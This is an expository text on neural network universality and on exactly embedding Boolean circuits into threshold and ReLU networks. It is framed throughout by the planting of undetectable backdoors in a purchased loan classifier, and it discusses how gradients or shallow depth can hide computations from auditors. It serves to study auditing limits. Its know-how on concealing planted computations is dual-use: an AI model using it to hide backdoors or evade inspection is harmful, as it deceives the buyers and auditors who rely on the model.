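# Universality of neural networks and the embedding of arbitrary computations

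## Neurons, circuits and three meanings of universality

In neural network theory, universality means that networks of very simple units can carry out every computation in some large class, given the right parameters. Results of this kind go back at least to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work of 1969, and mathematicians proved the best-known ones in the late 1980s. These results usually serve to reassure engineers that a network could in principle fit whatever function a problem requires. Cryptographers have since also used them to work out what a trained network could be doing on inputs that nobody has tried.

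That is a practical question for anyone who buys a model instead of training one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, which takes a customer's details and the amount requested and returns a yes or a no. The bank can hold back some labelled applications, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. This is an easy way to measure accuracy, but it is nearly useless for detecting errors on rare inputs. If the classifier goes wrong on one application in ten billion, a test on ten thousand has about one chance in a million of including such a case. If the bank also has the model file, it can ask which functions a file of that size could compute. Universality theorems are relevant to this question, but "universality" refers to three different claims, and the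 security arguments depend on only one of them.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as ν(x) = σ(w·x + b), where w holds the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. Two choices of σ matter here. A threshold neuron, or perceptron, outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise; the threshold is the bias with its sign reversed. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b), so it leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

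A feedforward network arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron reads the outputs of the layer before it, and nothing loops back. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers, leaving out the input, is the network's depth. (Authors count depth in slightly different ways, so figures from different papers do not always line up.)

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, how they are connected and which activation function they use. The weights, which from here on include the biases, are the network's numerical parameters. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) uses one symbol for the architecture and another for the full list of parameters. Engineers choose the architecture first, and training then searches for weights that make a measure of error small on a sample of data. Even small networks have many weights. *Lecture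 Notes* (2023), an introduction to network architectures, gives an example with three inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output, which has 70 connection weights and 16 biases.

Four threshold neurons can compute the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each of the first three neurons receives all three bits with weight 1, and their thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. The fourth neuron receives their outputs with weights 1, −1 and 1, and has threshold 1.

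| Number of ones in the input | Outputs of the three hidden neurons | Weighted sum at the last neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

This architecture has 16 adjustable numbers. If the last neuron's weights change from 1, −1, 1 to 0, 1, 0 and the other thirteen numbers stay the same, the network computes majority instead of parity. With 0, 0, 1 it computes the AND of all three bits. So the architecture alone doesn't determine the function. Different weights can also compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons, together with the numbers attached to them, changes the weight list but none of the outputs.

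The buyer can run all eight inputs when there are only three bits, so none of this is a problem. But 64 bits give about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### Circuits, and what "efficient" means

Computer scientists have an older way of measuring how hard a function on bits is, based on Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates that maps input bits to output bits. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) defines a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the length of the longest path through it. Computing the parity of two bits takes four gates: an OR, an AND, a NOT on the AND, and a final AND that combines the outputs of the OR and the NOT. Chaining two copies gives the parity of three bits with 8 gates and depth 6, and the same pattern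 handles n bits with 4(n − 1) gates.

In this literature, a computation is efficient if the number of steps or gates it uses grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Such a computation is said to run in polynomial time or have polynomial size. Parity on 100 bits takes 396 gates using the pattern above, while a table of its values has about 10^30 rows. A program that runs in polynomial time unrolls into circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. Even n^20 counts as efficient, and the definition concerns only growth, so by itself it implies nothing about a particular model of a particular size.

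Most functions fail this test badly. There are 2^(2^B) Boolean functions of B bits, which is already 256 for three bits. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) build a ReLU network for any such function with on the order of 2^B non-zero parameters, and they cite an old lower bound on circuits which shows that little improvement is possible for a generic function. The functions people write programs for are a tiny and unusual minority, and far smaller networks can compute them.

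### Three claims under one name

The three claims differ mostly in the order of "for every" and "there is", which determines what the weights may depend on.

| Claim | Order of the quantifiers | Who chooses the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Universal approximation | For every continuous function f on a bounded region and every error ε > 0, there is a network N such that, for every x in the region, N(x) is within ε of f(x). | Someone who already knows f and ε. A smaller ε may call for a larger network with all new weights. |
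| Exact embedding | For every circuit C, there is a network N of size polynomial in the size of C such that, for every bit string x, N(x) = C(x). | Someone who holds the circuit and translates it. No data and no training come in. |
| Universal network | There is one network U such that, for every target T in some class, there is a description E such that, for every input x, U(E, x) = T(x). | The builder, once, before anybody names a target. The user chooses only the description. |

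The basic universal approximation theorems do not bound the size of the network. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) proves a counterpart for Boolean functions and notes that, like the classical theorems, it guarantees existence regardless of how hard the function is to represent. Refined versions of the classical theorems do give sizes, but these traditionally depend on how smooth the function is, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to compute. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) compares the square root with a typical path of Brownian motion (the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle). The two are equally rough by the standard measure, so the classical bound for an error of ε is on the order of ε^−2 neurons for both. Counting the elementary operations needed to compute the square root lowers its bound to ε^−1.

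The gap is much wider for the problem of finding shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of k points. The smoothness bound grows like ε to the power −ck² for some constant c, whereas translating the textbook algorithm gives growth like log(1/ε) for fixed k. These counts cover operations on real numbers and leave out how many digits the weights need.

Exact embedding starts from the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues use a lemma stating that for every Boolean circuit of depth d whose gates have a bounded number of inputs, there is a perceptron network of depth d that computes the same function. The lemma doesn't bound the network's size, but a bound follows from their proof, which replaces each gate with a single perceptron and adds "repeat" neurons that carry values to later layers. For a circuit with s gates and n inputs, this construction needs at most d(s + n) neurons,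 which is polynomial in s and n.

ReLU networks can do the same. For instance, *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) computes the AND of two bits with the single neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) replaces every gate with up to three inputs by a constant-size subnetwork, which turns the circuit for any efficiently computable function into a network. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) also bounds the precision of the weights. It converts a circuit of depth d into a ReLU network of depth 2d, with polynomial width and weights that take polynomially many bits to write down. The bound on precision matters because a weight with unlimited digits could hold an unlimited amount of information, which would make a small neuron count meaningless.

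Conversely, *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* cites Wolfgang Maass's result that very general families of networks can be converted into circuits of threshold gates, with at most a constant factor more depth and a polynomial increase in size. Circuit size is therefore a reasonable measure, to within a polynomial, of what a network can compute on bits.

A universal network is a single network that can reproduce every target model in a given class. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that such networks exist for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in a simplified form with only attention layers. All the internal weights stay fixed, and the target model's description is encoded in the embedding, the matrix that converts raw input into the vectors on which the network operates. They compare this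 to the universal Turing machine, a single machine that runs any program it receives as input. They also distinguish it from universal approximation and from Turing-completeness. In the Turing-completeness results they have in mind, each Turing machine may get its own network with its own weights.

### Parity under each claim

Three-bit parity is defined only at the eight corners of a cube, so the universal approximation theorem does not apply until parity is extended to a continuous function on the whole cube. One such extension is a zigzag in s, the sum of the three inputs, which rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, falls to 0 at s = 2 and rises to 1 again at s = 3. The theorem then gives a network that stays within 0.1 of the zigzag everywhere on the cube, and rounding its output at the corners recovers parity exactly. The theorem does not give the number of neurons needed, but three ReLU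 neurons are enough here because the zigzag is exactly ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2).

Exact embedding starts from the circuit of 8 gates. Replacing its gates with perceptrons gives 13 neurons in six layers, 8 for the gates and 5 to carry values forward. The network in the table of outputs above has only four neurons, so the translation gives only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed. Threshold neurons are good at counting, so two layers of them can compute parity on n bits with a number of hidden neurons proportional to n. Polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity at any constant depth, even if each gate can take any number of inputs.

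A universal network for three-bit functions can take the function to compute as part of its input. It has eleven inputs: three data bits and an eight-bit table that lists the desired output for each data input from 000 to 111, in order. Each row of the table has a hidden threshold neuron that outputs 1 when the data bits match that row and the table has a 1 there, and a final neuron takes the OR of the hidden neurons' outputs. These nine neurons, with fixed weights, compute parity when the table is 01101001, majority when it is 00010111, and each of the other 254 functions when given its table. For long inputs, a full table would be impractically large, and a workable design would instead take a list of gates or a set of encoded weights.

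### The claim that security arguments need

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key change a model's output by slightly changing the input. To plant it, the model's seller must put a specific cryptographic algorithm inside the classifier. The algorithm is efficient by definition, so it has a circuit of polynomial size. By exact embedding, it also has a network of polynomial size, which the seller can build and deliver. Universal approximation alone would guarantee only that a suitable network exists, possibly with more neurons than any computer could store.

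The exact embedding argument requires the bound on size. Exactness mostly doesn't matter on bit inputs, because rounding removes any error below one half, as it did with parity.

The same bound also limits what the buyer has to fear. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^16,000,000 possible settings, but there are 2^16,777,216 Boolean functions of just 24 bits, so no such architecture can compute all of them. The claim that "these weights could compute anything" is therefore false unless it is restricted to computations that fit in the network.

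Training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026), a study of Boltzmann machines (networks of randomly switching units), lists as an open question whether everything that can be represented efficiently can also be learned efficiently. A seller who writes the weights by hand only needs suitable weights to exist, but someone who fears hidden computations that nobody planted also needs a reason to expect training to produce them.

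## What universal approximation theorems guarantee

The universal approximation theorem that people usually quote concerns networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

where N is the number of hidden neurons and the α's are the weights of an output neuron that only adds. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for sigmoidal activation functions, which tend to 1 for large positive inputs and to 0 for large negative ones. Let σ be any continuous sigmoidal function. Then for every continuous function f on the unit cube (the points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1) and every ε > 0, there is a sum G of this form such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube. Cybenko adds a proviso: nobody may limit the number of neurons or the size of the weights.

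The proof is by contradiction, so it shows that an approximating network exists without constructing one. If the sums G could not get close to every continuous function, a standard theorem of functional analysis would give a way to spread positive and negative mass over the cube so that every network averages to zero against it but some continuous function does not. Multiplying one neuron's weights and bias by larger and larger numbers sharpens its sigmoid into a step, which is 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other. Every piece of the cube cut off by a flat boundary must therefore have total mass zero. Cybenko shows that this is possible only if there is no mass at all, which contradicts the existence of a continuous function with a nonzero average.

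Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a different proof in the same year. *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes by Sutherland (2025), sketches a short version in which sums of exponentials approximate any continuous function and sums of sigmoids approximate each exponential. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended the theorem to every continuous non-polynomial activation function, including ReLU. Polynomials fail because adding neurons can't raise the degree of G above that of σ. If σ is a cubic, for example, G has degree at most three and can't follow a curve with ten peaks.

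Cybenko also proved a version for classifiers, which jump between classes and so are not continuous. For any division of the cube into finitely many measurable regions, some network gives nearly the right label everywhere except on a set of volume at most ε. As he points out, the theorem does not control where the errors lie, so it is a weak guarantee about rare inputs. If a classifier returns 1 on one ten-billionth of the cube and 0 elsewhere, a network that outputs 0 everywhere meets the standard for ε equal to one billionth, even though it mislabels every input in the small region.

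### A staircase in one dimension

For a function of one input, the network is easy to build by hand. A function f on [0,1] is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, so its graph is nowhere steeper than L. Sutherland proves that one hidden layer of L/ε threshold neurons, rounded up to a whole number, can approximate any such f with error at most ε.

Cut [0,1] into N equal pieces that start at t₀ = 0, t₁ = 1/N, t₂ = 2/N and so on. Hidden neuron i has threshold tᵢ, so it outputs 1 once x reaches tᵢ. Set the output weight of neuron 0 to f(0), and the output weight of each later neuron to the change in f since the previous starting point, f(tᵢ) − f(tᵢ₋₁). If x lies in the piece that starts at t_k, then neurons 0 to k are on, and the network outputs

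f(0) + [f(t₁) − f(0)] + … + [f(t_k) − f(t_{k−1})] = f(t_k).

Since x is at most 1/N from t_k, the error is at most L/N, which is at most ε when N ≥ L/ε.

For f(x) = x² the steepest slope is 2, so keeping the error below 0.1 takes 20 neurons. At x = 0.52, eleven of them are on and the network outputs 0.25, but the true value is 0.2704. The worst error is 0.0975, at x = 1. Keeping the error below 0.001 takes 2,000 neurons.

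Sutherland notes that a function with flat stretches needs fewer steps, because a new step is only necessary once f has changed by more than ε. But no staircase does much better on the straight line f(x) = Lx, which needs at least L/(2ε) steps because each step can only cover a stretch on which f changes by at most 2ε. A single ReLU neuron, by contrast, computes this line exactly, and 16 of them approximate x² to within 0.001 by joining points on the curve with straight segments.

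### Why the count explodes with more inputs

The same idea works for d inputs, with a grid in place of a row of pieces. The cells have a width δ small enough that f changes by at most ε within each one. For each cell, a small group of neurons detects whether x is inside it and is assigned the output value for that cell. Sutherland gives a three-layer ReLU version with on the order of 1/δ^d neurons. This version bounds only the average error over the cube, and it uses very large weights.

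If L = 2, ε = 0.1 and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the cells have width 0.05. There are then 400 cells for two inputs, about 10^13 for ten and about 10^130 for a hundred.

Sutherland states that exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions, and a counting argument shows why. The cube can be divided into 10^d cells of width 0.1, each containing a pyramid with slope 2 that either rises to 0.1 or drops to −0.1 at the centre. There are 2^(10^d) ways to choose the pyramids, and each gives a different function. Any two of these functions differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no network can approximate both with an error below 0.1 everywhere. Each function therefore needs its own network, so the weights must be able to store at least 10^d bits in total, whatever the architecture or activation function. This is ten billion bits for ten inputs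 and 10^100 bits for a hundred.

This bound applies to the functions of a given steepness that are hardest to approximate. Some functions need far smaller networks, as in the shortest-path example in the previous section.

### Narrow networks

A network can also be deep and narrow instead of shallow and wide. The staircase for x² can be built with 20 neurons side by side or with 20 layers of three neurons each. In each of these layers, one ReLU neuron passes on x, another passes on the running total, and a threshold neuron tests whether x has reached the next step.

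Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, determine exactly how narrow the layers of a ReLU network can be if depth is unlimited. For d_x inputs and d_y outputs, the minimum width is the larger of d_x + 1 and d_y when the error is averaged over the inputs. A classifier with 20 inputs and one output thus needs width 21. For the worst-case error, they prove that this formula fails for ReLU alone but holds if some neurons may be threshold neurons, so width two is enough for the staircase.

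The exact minimum width depends on the activation function. For leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of replacing them with 0, *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) gives the largest of d_x, d_y and 2. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) restates the known result that two layers are enough for any non-polynomial activation function if the width is unlimited. The same paper cites functions that deep, narrow networks can approximate with few parameters but shallow networks can approximate only with enormous width.

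None of these results limits the total number of neurons. The pyramids still need 10^d bits of weights, and a narrow network has to store them across many layers.

### A fixed number of neurons

Some theorems do fix the total. They go back to Andrey Kolmogorov, who proved in 1957 that every continuous function of d variables on the unit cube can be written as

f(x) = g₀(h₀₁(x₁) + … + h₀d(x_d)) + … + g₂d(h₂d,₁(x₁) + … + h₂d,d(x_d)),

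where every g and h is a continuous function of one variable. This looks like a network of fixed size. However, as Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, point out, its activation functions depend on the target. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus removed that dependence in 1999. They constructed a single activation function with which a number of neurons proportional to d is enough for every continuous target and every error.

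A simple version of the trick, for one input, shows how this can be possible. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be numbered, and for any continuous function on [0,1] and any error, some polynomial on the list is close enough. Let σ be a continuous activation function whose graph between 2m and 2m + 1 is a copy of polynomial number m on [0,1], for every m. The neuron σ(x + 2m) then computes polynomial m exactly, because the bias 2m selects that part of the graph. The network needs only this one neuron, and its only adjustable parameter is the whole number m, which may have to be extremely large.

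Shen and colleagues use a much plainer activation function. It is a triangular wave between 0 and 1 for positive inputs and x/(|x| + 1) for negative inputs. With this function, a network with 11 hidden layers of width 36d(2d + 1) can approximate any continuous function on the d-dimensional cube to any accuracy. The width is 108 for one input and 7,560 for ten. Only 5,437(d + 1)(2d + 1) of the parameters need adjusting (32,622 for one input), and this number stays the same as the error shrinks.

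In this case the digits of the weights can hold the information. Consider a triangular wave applied to wa₁, wa₂, …, wa_K, where w is a single adjustable weight and the a's are fixed numbers that satisfy no linear equation with whole-number coefficients. A classical result of number theory implies that some w brings all K outputs within 0.05 of any K target values between 0 and 1. There are at least 10^K lists of targets so far apart that no w can work for two of them, so w must have at least 10^K possible values, or about 3.3 bits for each target. A million targets would take about 3.3 million bits in one weight. Shen and colleagues call the general problem the "curse of memory". They warn that the necessary precision might grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but note that a larger network can reduce it.

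Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, use the ordinary ReLU and fix all the weights. For each number of inputs they construct one network, of width at most 12, that takes x, the error ε and a number that encodes the target function. The user then feeds the network's output back into it T times. To encode a continuous function, they take a sequence of increasingly accurate piecewise linear approximations and write their descriptions one after another as the digits of a single number between 0 and 1, which generally has infinitely many digits. The information about the target is therefore in an input instead of the weights, and T depends on how hard the target is to compute. If a program can produce an approximation in time t, T is polynomial in t and in the number of binary digits of accuracy.

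### Counting what finite weights can do

Real computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the counting argument from the earlier million-weight example applies to any architecture. An architecture with W weights of b bits each has 2^(Wb) possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, so an architecture that can compute all of them must satisfy Wb ≥ 2^n.

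| Input bits n | Possible inputs 2^n | Fewest 16-bit weights that could cover every function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 65,536 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 67 million |
| 34 | about 17 billion | about 1.07 billion |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 1.2 × 10^18 |

A model with a billion 16-bit weights holds 16 billion bits, which is slightly too few for 34 input bits, or a little over four bytes. A thousand times as many weights would raise the limit only to 44 bits.

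The true limits are even tighter, because many settings compute the same function. A single threshold neuron with two input bits has three parameters, so at 16 bits each it has 2^48 settings. These settings compute only 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits, all except parity and its negation.

The count also limits what the fixed-size networks can do in practice. The one-input network of Shen and colleagues has 32,622 adjustable parameters, which hold 1,043,904 bits if each is a 32-bit number. The pyramid argument with slope 1 and an error of 4 × 10⁻⁷ requires about 1.25 million bits. So with 32-bit parameters, this network cannot approximate every function of one variable with slope at most 1 to within that error. The theorem remains true because it assumes real-number parameters with unlimited digits.

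But counting doesn't identify which functions the model can't compute. The billion-weight model can easily compute the parity of 64 bits, for example. Counting can't rule out a suspected hidden computation if it has a small circuit.

### Networks that compute in floating point

The classical theorems assume exact arithmetic as well as unlimited weights. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of leading digits, and round the result of every operation. In the 16-bit format float16, the next number after 1 is about 1.00098. Adding 0.0004 to 1 therefore gives 1 again, and so does adding it a second time. Adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives 1.00098. Graphics processors add long sums in an order that depends on the hardware, so a proof that relies on exact sums may fail on a real machine.

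Rounding also helps, because it is a nonlinear operation. Under exact arithmetic, a network whose activation function is the identity (σ(x) = x) can only compute weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant. In float16, though, the numbers just above 1,024 are spaced 1 apart. Two layers that add 1,024 to an x between 0 and 1 and then subtract it therefore act as a threshold neuron, giving 0 for x up to 0.5 and 1 for anything larger.

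*Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) studies ReLU and threshold networks in floating-point arithmetic and defines approximation so that the unavoidable error from rounding the target doesn't count against the network. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a stronger result that covers most common activation functions and even the identity. For any function on the cube from −1 to 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network outputs the correctly rounded value at every floating-point input in the cube. This exact equality is possible because the cube contains only finitely many floating-point inputs, whereas a theorem over the real numbers has to cover uncountably many. They also showed that programs made only of floating-point additions and multiplications,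 with no loops or branches, can reproduce any floating-point program that halts on all finite inputs.

These results assumed a fixed left-to-right order of addition and perfectly rounded activation functions. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, drop both assumptions. Four layers are enough to represent every function on a wide range of floating-point inputs, whatever the order of addition. For sigmoid and tanh, among others, this holds even if the activation function's last digits are slightly off. The main requirement is that the first layer gives different outputs for any two different inputs, because later layers can't recover a difference lost in the first.

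Correctly rounded cosine fails this test on a domain that contains both very small and fairly large numbers. Distinguishing 0 from the smallest positive number requires an enormous weight, which makes the larger inputs overflow. With a smaller weight, the difference between the two numbers is so small that it disappears, either when the neuron adds its bias or because cosine is nearly flat around zero.

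Exact representation is still subject to the counting bound. A function from one float16 number to another has about 65,000 possible input values and 16 output bits for each, so an architecture that can represent every such function needs about 65,000 16-bit weights. For functions of two float16 numbers it needs about 4.3 billion weights, and for functions of three, about 2.8 × 10^14. The depth can stay at four layers, but the width has to grow to hold what is in effect a lookup table.

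Auditors and attackers often search for inputs with unusual effects by using a network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point network can compute nearly any chosen function while the standard algorithm for gradients returns nearly any other chosen values. The computed gradient can even be zero at every input, so an auditor cannot treat a zero gradient as proof that the function is constant. This is also an existence theorem, and it does not imply that a practical model of a given size could be built this way.

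### Size and the cost of finding the weights

A password check on 64 bits outputs 1 for one particular string and 0 for all others. It extends to a continuous function on the 64-dimensional cube with L = 1, so the approximation theorems apply. With an error of 0.4, rounding still gives the right answer, and the grid has three cells along each side, or about 3.4 × 10^30 in total. Yet a single threshold neuron can compute the check exactly, with weight 1 for each bit that should be 1, weight −1 for each bit that should be 0, and a threshold equal to the number of ones in the password.

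The general construction greatly overestimates the network size needed because it uses only the steepness of the function. Cryptographic checks are harder than this one, but they also have short programs, which a bound based on steepness cannot reflect.

The theorems also don't limit how much computation it takes to find the weights. Cybenko's proof doesn't provide any weights. The grid construction does, but it requires the target's value in every cell, which takes about 3.4 × 10^30 evaluations for the password check. Training needs only a sample of these values, but it may not find the network that the theorems show to exist. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is NP-hard (no known efficient method solves every case) even for a single ReLU neuron with squared error.

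Image classifiers give a practical example of the gap. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any robust classifier, meaning one that small changes to its input cannot fool, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions and can be proven robust by a simple automatic check. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they report accuracy above 99% for ordinary networks and below 63% for the best networks with proven robustness. If a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for these images, then there is also a network that is just as accurate and can be proven robust, but nobody had trained one by 2025.

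Sutherland makes the same point with a more extreme example, the function that gives the next bit in a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some neural network closely approximates that function, and so does some gigantic decision tree. People rarely conclude from this that a decision tree on their laptop might be emulating such a person.

The seller in the bank example therefore needs exact embedding, which starts from the program. Sutherland cites the result that if a program computes a Boolean function in at most T steps, a network of size on the order of T² computes it too.

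## Building a Boolean circuit out of neurons

The seller in the bank example starts with a program, which unrolls into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Turning that circuit into a network is mostly routine, because a single neuron can implement any one of these gates. Fitting the circuit into a network of fixed size that already classifies loans is harder.

### One threshold neuron per gate

Goldwasser and colleagues use four kinds of perceptron, and the following weights work for them.

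| Gate | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 | the input is 0 |
| Repeat | 1 | 1 | the input is 1 |

For AND, the four possible inputs give weighted sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only 2 reaches the threshold. OR has the same sums but a lower threshold. For NOT, the input 0 gives a sum of 0, which reaches the threshold, and the input 1 gives −1, which doesn't.

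Each gate goes in the layer whose number is the length of the longest path from the circuit's inputs to that gate. Its inputs then all come from earlier layers, and chains of Repeat neurons carry forward any values that don't come from the layer directly before. It follows, layer by layer, that every neuron outputs the same bit as its gate. A circuit of depth d therefore becomes a perceptron network of depth d, which is the lemma that Goldwasser and colleagues rely on.

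The lemma assumes that each gate has a bounded number of inputs. This assumption is unnecessary for AND and OR, since the AND of 100 bits is one neuron with threshold 100. The choice of gates matters more, because no single threshold neuron computes XOR (the parity of two bits), so each XOR gate in a circuit needs two layers of neurons.

The parity of three bits x, y and z takes two XORs in a row. Layer 1 computes the OR and the AND of x and y. Layer 2 negates the AND and repeats the OR, and layer 3 takes the AND of those two values, which gives u, the XOR of x and y. Three Repeat neurons carry z through these layers, and layers 4 to 6 then compute the XOR of u and z in the same way. This gives the 13 neurons in six layers described in the first section. A smaller network is possible because a single neuron with weights 1 for the OR and −1 for the AND and threshold 1 outputs 1 exactly when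 the OR is on and the AND is off. Using it in each XOR to replace the NOT, the Repeat for the OR, and the final AND reduces the network to 8 neurons in four layers.

### The same gates with ReLU

ReLU neurons output numbers instead of bits, but they can still compute logic gates when their inputs are bits. ReLU(x + y − 1) is AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is OR, and ReLU(1 − x) is NOT. XOR is ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), which takes two neurons.

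| x + y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The subtraction doesn't require an extra layer, because it can be included in the next layer's weights. To give the XOR a weight of 3, a neuron in the next layer gives the first ReLU a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −6. The same method converts any threshold neuron with whole-number weights and threshold into a difference of two ReLUs. If t is the neuron's weighted sum minus its threshold, then ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 when t is 0 or more and 0 when t is −1 or less.

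The selector, ReLU(a − s) + ReLU(b + s − 1), is the most useful gate for embedding one computation in another. It returns a when the control bit s is 0 and b when s is 1.

| a, b | Output when s = 0 | Output when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Three-bit parity now takes three neurons in the first layer, two in the second, and an output neuron that computes a weighted sum. In the first layer, two neurons compute the XOR of x and y, and the third carries z as ReLU(z). For x = y = z = 1, the first layer gives 2, 1 and 1, so u = 2 − 2·1 = 0 and u + z = 1. The second layer gives 1 and 0, and the output is 1.

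| Construction for three-bit parity | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold neuron for every gate, plus repeats | 13 | 6 |
| The same without NOT gates | 8 | 4 |
| Two ReLU XORs | 6 | 3 |
| Threshold neurons that count the ones | 4 | 2 |
| ReLU zigzag in the sum of the bits | 4 | 2 |

A binary tree of ReLU XORs computes the parity of 64 bits with 126 neurons in six hidden layers, plus the output. A threshold network can compute the same function by counting the ones, using 64 hidden neurons and one output neuron in two layers.

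### Why counting saves depth

In a circuit of two-input gates, each layer can at most double the number of circuit inputs that affect a gate's output, so any function that depends on all of 64 bits needs depth at least 6. The majority of 63 bits also needs depth at least 6 in such a circuit, but a single threshold neuron computes it with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 32.

Part of this saving comes from reading many inputs at once, but circuits of AND and OR gates with unlimited inputs can still need far more gates than circuits of threshold neurons. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of 64 bits as an OR of ANDs, where the ANDs may read the bits or their negations. Each AND that can output 1 must read all 64 bits, because otherwise flipping an unread bit would change the parity while the AND still output 1. Each of these ANDs therefore outputs 1 for exactly one 64-bit input.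 Since 2^63 inputs have an odd number of ones, the circuit needs about 9 × 10^18 ANDs, compared with 65 threshold neurons.

More layers reduce the size of a circuit for parity, but with any fixed number of layers the size still grows faster than every polynomial. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved this in the early 1980s. The idea is to fix most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs a 1, so both become constant. The gates with few inputs left are simple enough to merge with the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer. After a few rounds almost nothing remains of the circuit, but it must still compute parity (or its negation) on the surviving bits, which depends on every one of them.

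Majority is also hard for these circuits, because a small shallow circuit for majority would give one for parity. Padding the input with constant zeros or ones turns majority into a test of whether at least k of the bits are 1, for any k, and a constant number of further layers of AND and OR can compute parity from those tests.

Shallow threshold networks can carry out complex computations. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov, who wrote the decryption algorithm of a lattice-based encryption scheme, including its secret key, as a depth-2 perceptron network. Nobody has proved that even one function with an efficient program needs threshold networks whose depth grows with the input length when their size is polynomial. So an auditor can't rule out a hidden computation just because the network has few layers.

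### Turning a network back into a circuit

A Boolean circuit can also simulate a neural network, because a network on a real machine works with a fixed number of bits. The network's basic operations are multiplication, addition and ReLU, and a circuit can compute each of them.

The parity circuit is already most of an adder. In each column of a binary addition, the sum digit is the parity of the two digits and the incoming carry, and the outgoing carry is their majority. The eight-gate parity circuit already computes the AND of x and y and the AND of u and z, and the OR of these two is the majority, so nine gates handle one column. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the school method takes 256 ANDs and 15 additions of 16 columns, or about 2,400 gates. ReLU can be computed by taking the AND of each digit with the negated sign bit. A fully connected network with a million 16-bit weights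 multiplies by each weight once per input, so its circuit has well over two billion gates, though the number of gates still grows only polynomially.

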